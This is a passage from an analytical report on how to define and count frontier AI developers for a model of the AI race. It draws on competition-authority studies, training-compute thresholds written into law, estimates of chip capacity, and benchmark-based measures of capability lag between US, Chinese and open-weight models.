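2. Companies that are already powerful in products such as phones, search or office software could steer users towards their own AI or a partner's.
3. Partnerships could strengthen the market power of companies that already have it.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) focused on Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving these six companies. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that the CMA had at first been curious but now had "real concerns".

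Only four of the CMA's six companies are on the candidate list. The CMA was looking for market power, so it began with the companies that control chips, cloud services and access to users. An analyst who treated those six as the frontier competitors would include Apple and Nvidia but leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most likely to win the race.

Several of the facts behind these reports have since changed. In 2024 the CMA cited waits of up to a year for Nvidia's H100 chip, but Japan's 2025 report found that supply had increased and the chips were easier to get. The 2023 review raised the possibility that developers would run out of good public text within three years, and left open whether AI-written text could fill the gap. By spring 2024, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google were training on such text. The review also left open whether anyone would keep releasing strong open-weight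 models. Chinese developers that were not on its list now release many of them.

### The OECD's frontier of quality and price

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, published in June 2026, is a better guide to the present. It uses a measure called the AI Economic Frontier in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025). A model is on this frontier in a given month if no other model is better at the same or a lower price, or equally good at a lower price. Quality is an index of benchmark results, which the OECD's *AIKoD data* describes as a weighted sum of four scores. Price is what customers pay per token through the cloud.

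An example with invented figures shows how this differs from the frontier in a race.

| Model | Quality | Price per million tokens | On the economic frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | $10 | Yes, nothing is better |
| B | 68 | $10 | No, A is better at the same price |
| C | 50 | $1 | Yes, nothing as good is cheaper |
| D | 45 | $2 | No, C is better and cheaper |

The OECD's frontier includes Model C, which is twenty points behind the leader, but excludes Model B, which is only two points behind and whose developer is a serious rival in any race. The OECD designed the measure for buyers choosing a model. A race analyst who used its count of frontier developers would include some because of their low prices and leave out others that are close behind the leader.

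That count rose from two to eight in three years. The OECD describes the eight as a mix of large technology companies and AI specialists from the United States and China. In the 2025 work, André and colleagues found five or six developers taking turns at the frontier, among them OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Anthropic, with around ten more close behind.

Below the frontier, the OECD counted 9 developers offering language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. The starting count of developers is much lower than the British figure, since Stanford's list already had about 50 developer headings in August 2023. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. The OECD counts language models in active use, while Stanford also included research projects, models that nobody outside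 the developer could use and models that don't handle language.

Models do not stay on the economic frontier for long. André and colleagues found that better or cheaper models replaced 30 percent of the models on it in an average month. If every model faced the same risk of replacement, the average stay would be a little over three months, which fits the OECD's 2026 statement that presence at the frontier lasts "only a few months". But a developer that replaces its own model adds to this turnover without losing its place, so the group of companies at the frontier could be fairly stable even when turnover among models is high.

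The OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic and its leadership highly contested, which is consistent because a handful of companies can compete fiercely. It bases the claim of oligopoly on the high cost of entry. It has no market shares to support that claim because, as it acknowledges, they are difficult to obtain. The CMA had the same difficulty almost three years earlier.

### What the fall in prices shows

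The OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half every twelve months. The index adjusts for quality, so it falls when a new model costs the same as the old one but performs better. The OECD's finding that prices fell sharply in every part of the market is therefore compatible with Du's finding that flagship prices showed no steady decline.

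Falling prices are only modest evidence of competition, because a monopolist whose costs fell as quickly would usually cut its prices too. Customers' total bills may also be rising, since AI agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do.

The brief's findings on geography are less reassuring. Developers in the United States and China make the overwhelming majority of leading models, and the OECD estimates that American investment in AI in 2025 was more than twice that of the other OECD countries. A field of eight developers may look fairly open to a company choosing a model, but a government worried about depending on foreign AI would see that most of the leading models come from two countries.

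### Studies from Japan and India

Authorities elsewhere have mostly avoided counting developers. Japan's note concentrates on infrastructure and puts one company's share of the world market for graphics processors, the chips most used for training, at about 80 percent without naming the company. It is clearly Nvidia, whose 2023 share the OECD puts at 90 percent. Both figures come from other publications, so there is no agreed figure even for the layer whose market share is best known.

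Some people who spoke to the Japanese authority expected generative AI to remain an oligopoly because of the leaders' technology and money. The authority also saw room for Japanese developers to build better Japanese-language models than the large foreign companies. Developers that succeeded would belong in a study of the Japanese market but probably not in a model of the global race. *Big Tech generative AI practices emerge as antitrust concerns, Japan study finds* (Sakamaki, 2026) reports that a further Japanese survey in April 2026 raised concerns about AI built into smartphone operating systems and about cloud companies' licensing practices.

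The Competition Commission of India's 2025 study names OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta as examples of the major players in foundation models worldwide. It doesn't list Anthropic, although Anthropic's models accounted for about half of the tokens on OpenRouter early that year. The omission is weak evidence of Anthropic's position, because the list was only illustrative and the study was mainly about how Indian businesses use AI. It is a good reason not to copy a list of competitors from a study with another purpose.

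### Will the market concentrate?

Economists who expect concentration start from the cost of training. A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model. A $1 billion run costs $100 per user for a developer with 10 million users and $10 per user for one with 100 million. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that such economies of scale may push the market towards fewer firms.

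Their emphasis has shifted, however. In a 2023 draft, they saw a tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models. By 2024 they were describing fierce competition among the leading developers, with concentration as a future danger. When the think tank cep reassessed the sector, it also found models more competitive than it had expected.

The CMA's 2023 review identified one reason scale might matter less than in other digital markets. Every answer a model gives uses computing power, so an extra user costs the developer something, whereas an extra user of a social network costs almost nothing. The evidence on learning from user feedback was mixed. Staff have to check feedback before it can improve a model, but one company with a large user base said that more feedback was still as useful as ever.

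The best models may also help their developers build the next ones, creating a feedback loop in research. The CMA treated this as speculation in 2023. In 2026 the OECD listed self-improving capabilities among the ordinary features of the model layer, and warned that rapid progress could give a handful of companies a definitive advantage. Of the arguments that the market will concentrate, this one matters most to a race analyst, because the feedback loop would turn a small lead into a large one.

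This debate assumes that there is a single AI market, which the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) denies. ICLE's comments to the Japanese authority include a section on the difficulty of defining markets in AI. If ICLE is right, the OECD's eight developers are not the competitors in any particular market, and a concentration figure for them would mean little. The objection matters less for a race model, which doesn't need a market.

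The evidence up to spring 2026 supports the view that the market is competitive now. More developers reach the economic frontier than in 2023, and their models don't stay there long. Three years of competition don't refute the argument for concentration, because it rests on costs and feedback loops whose full effects may take years to appear. An analyst could reasonably count many developers as frontier competitors in 2026 and still expect that number to shrink over a race lasting several years.

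### Using a market study in a race model

These studies are most useful to a race analyst for their information on inputs. In Gan's model, each lab advances on its own computing power. According to the Japanese note, only a few developers, such as the largest technology companies and leading start-ups, have their own. The rest rent it, sometimes from a company that also trains models. The first risk the CMA identifies is that such a company might restrict a rival's supply. A race model with independent labs omits this risk, so it may treat a developer as a full competitor when another lab in the race can slow it down.

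If leads last only a few months, today's ranking is weak evidence about who will finish first. But the OECD's turnover figures need careful reading, because a model can join its frontier through a price cut, without any research progress. A race analyst would want to know how often a different developer takes the lead in model quality, regardless of price.

The OECD's frontier relies on published prices, so, like the hypothetical monopolist test, it misses models that a developer keeps for itself. Restricted releases are also hard to classify, because most customers can't use them but they could be the most important models in a race. Anthropic limited its Mythos models to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons, which the OECD cites as an example of how early partnerships can give some companies an undue advantage.

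None of the studies estimates a developer's chance of winning, and their lists go out of date quickly. Stanford's 2023 list had no entry for DeepSeek. Less than a year and a half later, DeepSeek released R1, which André and colleagues place at the very top of AI capabilities. A race model that covers several years should allow for at least one developer that nobody has listed yet.

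## Defining the frontier by training compute

The market studies lacked comparable figures on users or revenue for some developers. Training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations), doesn't depend on customers or prices, so analysts could use it to rank developers on a common scale, including laboratories that have never sold anything.

Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training begins, but warns that it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Compute is also an indirect measure of competitive position, because more compute may not produce a more capable model, and a more capable model may not give its developer a better chance of winning.

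### Estimating a training run

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much data it learned from can use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to process it and four more to work out the adjustments, or six in total. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25, floating-point operations (FLOP).

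The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, 16,000 of them would need about 69 days for a run the size of Llama's.

Many developers publish none of the numbers needed to calculate training compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. For several of them, it estimated compute by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute was known. When Epoch tested this method, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25,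 which would have put it above the EU's legal threshold of 10^25.

Epoch rated nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The measure is therefore least reliable for the three developers most analysts would name first. Where Epoch inferred their compute from benchmark scores, those estimates are also not independent evidence of capability.

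### Thresholds written into law

| Law or draft | Threshold (FLOP) | Main qualification | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developers can contest the classification | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Strictest duties only above $500 million revenue | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same revenue tier | Takes effect January 2027 |
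| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same revenue tier, plus yearly outside audits | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Follows California's definition | Draft in the US House |

The EU set its threshold to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so compute is the usual criterion but not the only one.

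The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP dates from an executive order of October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The Biden administration used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. California then adopted it for SB 53, a transparency law. The stated aim in the law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is to track the frontier without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

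Every developer above California's threshold must publish basic information about its new models and report serious safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original also required computing costs above $100 million and covered models distilled from larger ones. Maldonado reports that the amendment replaced both provisions with California's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois uses the same threshold and revenue tier.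 Illinois was the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

All of these laws identify whom to regulate, and those developers are not necessarily the competitors in a race. Under the revenue tier, for example, a laboratory with billions from investors but no sales would escape the strictest duties, yet it could win a race. The amending bill in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it limits "developer" to people and nongovernmental organisations. A government laboratory would fall outside it, although Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a public project can change how fast private firms race.

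Under the American wording, a company becomes a frontier developer when it *starts* a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, even if the model never goes on sale. That part of the wording would suit a race model well, but outsiders seldom know when such a run starts.

### How fast a fixed threshold fills up

Developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models such thresholds will cover. They projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, and assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release. They then divided that amount among larger and smaller models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

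| What they counted | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| New models each year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The last row uses a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a new model would qualify at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the threshold rises, the forecast number of qualifying models barely changes between 2025 and 2028.

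That stability comes largely from the forecast's assumptions. Runs within a factor of ten of the largest use about 90 percent of all training compute, and the largest run typically uses 16 percent. If the runs in this group are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, their average size is 39 percent of the largest. The number of runs is then 0.90 / (0.16 × 0.39), or about 14. Total compute doesn't appear in the calculation, so its growth doesn't change the result.

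The largest run's share does change the answer. At 5 percent, the same calculation gives 46 models, and at 50 percent, fewer than five. Kumar and Manning interpret this share as a sign of how concentrated development is at the largest scale, and they favoured lower values because they expected more developers to join. An analyst therefore can't use the 14 to 16 as evidence of how many competitors there will be, because that range already reflects an expectation that more will join. The historical count was also less steady than the forecast, at 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

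Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its median forecast for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute is 11 in 2030, but its two alternative scenarios give 3 and 56.

### Checking the forecast

The forecast for the lower threshold did well up to mid-2025. Kumar and Manning estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch had found 24 by then. About six months later, Epoch listed 33, which was on course for the 45 that Kumar and Manning expected by the end of 2025.

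The higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is much harder to check. They expected 7 models above it by the end of 2025 and 24 by the end of 2026. Epoch's mid-2025 list includes two models with estimates that high, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch called the second estimate speculative. Sexton still wrote of "only a handful" in May 2026, but relied on Epoch's 2025 figures.

Public data on training compute no longer seems to be up to date. Epoch AI's current summary of key findings lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Either growth has slowed sharply or developers have stopped disclosing their largest runs, and the second seems more likely.

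Secret training runs are a serious problem for a moving threshold, because the threshold depends entirely on the compute of the largest run. If a developer has secretly completed a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a model would need 5 × 10^26 FLOP to be within a factor of ten. On Epoch's figures, xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4 would be close to that line, and every other model with an estimate on the mid-2025 list would fall well short.

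### Turning models into developers

A count of models says little about the number of developers. The 165 models forecast for 2028 could come from a dozen developers with about fourteen each, or from sixty with fewer than three. To get from one to the other, an analyst can start from a dated list of models and work through it:

1. Remove models that do a different job. Epoch's list includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3.
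2. Combine models that share a base. Epoch's forecast treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 started from V3.
3. Group what is left by the company that did the training.
4. Remove companies that no longer train large models, such as Inflection.

Grouping by company also makes mistakes in the second step matter less. Epoch's list has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which probably build on other OpenAI models, but all of these models belong to the same developer.

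The table applies four rules to the mid-2025 list before any removals. One is the definition in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Another Epoch AI page uses the five largest, so anyone citing Epoch's "frontier models" should check which definition applies.

| Rule | Models | Developers | Who they are |
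|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 12 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Mistral, Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia, Inflection, Aramco |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 2 | xAI, Anthropic |
| Ten largest | 10 | 6 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Zhipu |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest | 6 | 5 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta |

The last three rows leave out eight models for which Epoch gave no figure, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of them could well have been among the ten largest, and including them might have removed Zhipu from the top ten.

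Neither fixed threshold gives a believable set of rivals. The 10^26 FLOP threshold excludes OpenAI and Google. The 10^25 threshold includes the Saudi oil company Aramco but excludes Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, although André and colleagues placed DeepSeek's R1 at the very top of AI capabilities. ByteDance and Huawei also pass but aren't on the candidate list, which is a good reason to reconsider that list before relying on compute.

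The factor-of-ten rule gives the most plausible answer, but partly by luck, because Google qualifies through Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a 2023 model, and Meta through Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. A stricter rule would require a finished model from the past year, but applying it would mean guessing the size of Google's newer models.

### Capability without a large training run

DeepSeek's absence shows the main weakness of the measure, which is that a developer can build a very capable model without an enormous training run. One way is distillation, where the developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

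A company that distils a rival's model may take customers from that rival within months, so a market study should probably include it. In a race to be first, the same company has to wait for somebody else to build a model before it can copy it. Its small training run may be a fair sign that it is unlikely to lead, unless it also does original research.

Training compute also leaves out much of the computing that reasoning models do, because they work through a question at length before answering. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate the training compute of o1 and o3 from their benchmark scores. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, and other later training, but not the operations a model uses to answer questions.

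Developers also differ in how much capability they get from their compute. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some people suspect xAI lacked improvements in training methods that its rivals had. Ranking developers by their largest known run would put xAI first, which few analysts would accept.

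Two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, adjusted a compute threshold for training efficiency in opposite directions. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, which would have included efficient newcomers. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *and* at a cost of more than $100 million, which would have excluded large runs that had become cheap. The early version's approach is better for identifying a set of competitors, with developers qualifying through either training compute or a capability test such as benchmark results.

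### What to include in the total

Careful people can also disagree about a model's training compute because they count different things. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the final training run, 1.5 × 10^25 on discarded versions, 1 × 10^25 on generating training data, and 3 × 10^25 on a "teacher" model whose outputs it used for distillation. The total is 8 × 10^25 if only the final run counts and 1.35 × 10^26 if everything does, and California's threshold lies between the two.

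*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting all the compute used to develop a model, including compute spent on discarded versions. It criticises Frontier Model Forum guidelines that leave those versions out, because a developer could use the exemption to stay below a legal threshold. The Forum represents the companies that these thresholds would regulate, so it has an interest in a narrow count.

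The cost of training a single model can be hard to isolate, as with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but that figure excluded the cost of R1, which served as a teacher for V3. R1 itself started from an earlier stage of V3, so any division of the cost between the two models is close to arbitrary. An analyst of competition can avoid this problem by adding up what DeepSeek spent on both.

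Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind open models that a developer downloads free from someone else, because tracing it is often impractical. Under that rule, a company could improve a near-frontier open-weight model and report very little compute. It would still depend on another developer for its next base model, so the low figure isn't entirely misleading about its independence.

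Counting all the compute that developers use for research and development suits an analyst better than counting only final training runs, because rivals compete with all of it. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, so the published training compute of a finished model leaves most of the total out.

### The compute a developer can command next year

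A training run also reflects only the computing power a developer used in the past. For a race that may last several years, it is more useful to know how much each developer will have for its next models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. The last column gives a rough estimate of the training compute each could have put into one model by using a quarter of its chips for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation.

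| Developer | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% range | Possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 0.9 × 10^27 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 0.8 × 10^27 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 0.5 × 10^27 |

All five developers are within a factor of three of one another, and each could have passed California's threshold several times over. This is better evidence that they are rivals than estimates of the sizes of their finished models, which rely on guesses and old releases. However, the ranges are wide, and the order of the top two is unknown.

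By the same arithmetic, a newcomer would need about 44,000 H100 equivalents for 90 days to make a run one tenth the size of the one OpenAI could make. A well-funded start-up could get that much computing power, but the requirement will rise. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. If that happened again in 2026, the newcomer would need about 174,000 H100 equivalents by the end of the year.

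Spending suggests the order could change. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A forecast based only on last year's capacity would not account for this spending.

The companies that own AI chips aren't always the ones that use them to build models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the developer that uses them, so chips that Anthropic rents from Google count as Anthropic's (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Microsoft and Amazon could therefore attempt a frontier training run if they took enough capacity back from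 their customers. An analyst could list both as potential entrants, but their chips alone don't show that they intend to enter or have the researchers to succeed.

SpaceX, xAI's parent, has started renting some of its data centres' capacity to Anthropic and Google. Those chips would strengthen two of xAI's rivals, so an analyst who credited all of SpaceX's chips to xAI would overstate xAI's position.

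### Losing access to chips

A government can cut off a developer's access to the rented chips it relies on. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

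Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst case, since the US could still grant some licences.

Even the worst case wouldn't obviously remove Moonshot from a race model. If it released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. At Gan's contest sensitivity, those three extra months would lower Moonshot's odds against any rival by about a fifth. The larger danger for Moonshot is that its future models would also be weaker, because its chip supply would be limited while its American rivals' capacity kept multiplying. If the gap widened every year, it could be reasonable to include Moonshot in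 a model of a two-year race but not a five-year one.

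## Defining the frontier by benchmark results and time lag

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, measure capability more directly than training compute does. Anyone with access to a model can run the public ones. A developer such as DeepSeek, which falls below the compute thresholds, can still qualify as a frontier competitor on its benchmark results.

An analyst can choose the frontier competitors from benchmark scores by counting the top few developers, every developer within a set number of points of the leader, or every developer whose capability lag is below a set limit. Capability lag is how many months after the leader a developer reaches the same measured capability.

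### Rank, score gap and lag

The scores in this example are invented. Developer A scored 140 twelve months ago, 148 five months ago and 160 one month ago, and had the highest score each time. Its four rivals have just released new models. The table gives each rival's lag as the time since A first scored at least as high as the rival's new model.

| Developer | Score | Points behind | Lag | Top three? | Within 10 points? | Within 6 months? |
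|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 152 | 8 | 1 month | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 147 | 13 | 5 months | yes | no | yes |
| D | 146 | 14 | 5 months | no | no | yes |
| E | 139 | 21 | 12 months | no | no | no |

The top-three rule admits three developers, the ten-point rule two, and the six-month rule four. The top-three rule ignores the gaps between scores, so it would still include C if C had scored 50 and the developers below it had scored less. The ten-point rule makes sense only if ten points mean the same thing at every level. Lag is the natural unit for a race model, since Gan's contest sensitivity applies to months of lead, but it changes in jumps. With two more points, C's lag would fall from five months to one. If nobody released anything for the next two months, the lags of C and D would both pass six months and the rule would exclude them, even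 though no score had changed.

Giving lag as a range is safer. C scored between A's 140 and 148, so it is five to twelve months behind. A straight line between those two releases gives about six months. The blogger scaling01 (2026) reports such a range in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, alongside a smooth trend fitted to many releases.

These figures all measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. In a race, the time the follower will need to match the leader's current best matters more, and estimating it requires a forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the backward-looking measure. In the same analysis, scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with a limited release, 11 months after it came out.

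### How the main measures work

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It assumes that each model has a single underlying capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, so nobody sets the weights by hand, and models need not have taken the same tests as long as each has at least four results. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and some Google DeepMind researchers worked on it, but Epoch AI controls the index.

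Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index itself. Version 5.0.1 averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Nearly all of the testing is in English. In the largest knowledge-work test, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models do much of the judging, and the firm uses panels drawn from all three developers to reduce the models' bias towards their own developer. scaling01 criticised an earlier version of the index for ignoring how hard each test is, and said it measured everyday usefulness rather than general capability. If so, the index would be more useful for analysing a market than a race.

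METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. Horizons in software engineering double about every four months, according to scaling01, so a model with a quarter of the leader's horizon would be about eight months behind. The estimated lag depends heavily on the doubling time. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. A model with a quarter of the leader's horizon on those tasks would be 16 months behind on the older estimate and about nine on the newer one.

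Preference leaderboards, such as Arena's, compute chess-style ratings from people's choices between pairs of answers. In July 2026, Kimi K3 led Arena's ranking for front-end code, which controls what a website's visitors see, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the usual chess scale, that lead means people would prefer Kimi K3's work about 57 percent of the time. These ratings are good evidence of what users like, but not of qualities users can't judge, such as the correctness of a long proof.

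### Where the candidates stood in mid-2026

The table shows the highest-scoring model from each of nine candidates in Epoch AI's mid-2026 data. The lag is the time from the day any developer first reached the same score to 16 June.

| Developer | Model | ECI | Error range | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158–170 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158–169 | 2 |
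| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 153–163 | 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 151–162 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 151–160 | 7 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 149–160 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 149–158 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 147–157 | at least 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 146–155 | at least 10 |

An eight-point cutoff includes four developers and excludes Alibaba by a tenth of a point. A six-month cutoff includes three and excludes Meta by five days. Both margins are too small to be meaningful with errors this large. Anthropic's two-month lag comes from a difference of 0.3 points. The table still supports a looser grouping, with OpenAI and Anthropic clearly in front. xAI, which had the largest known training run, ranks last of the nine.

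The Artificial Analysis (2026) index also had Anthropic and OpenAI in front in June, with Claude Fable 5 at 60, Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a score of 51 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4 Pro led Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 by a point on the Artificial Analysis index but was behind it on the ECI.

Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5 was in first place by 6 August, with a score of 63. In November, OpenAI had the second-best model. Most leads are short. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

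### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Most studies compare either open models with closed ones or Chinese models with American ones. The best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese since mid-2024, so the two comparisons usually give similar results.

For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from resampled scores and treated the two models as level if the open one scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* uses a simpler method. It sets thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every five percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds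 in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

Two governments run their own tests. CAISI, the American AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and fitted a statistical model much like Epoch AI's. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, matches a new open model to the older closed model that performs about as well on hacking tasks.

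| Estimate | What it compares | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, ECI | 3 |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, ECI | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 |
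| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, hacking | 4–7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, ECI | 4.4–5.3 |

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. Individual judgements of Kimi K3 varied more. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the gap was six months and thought it was at least four.

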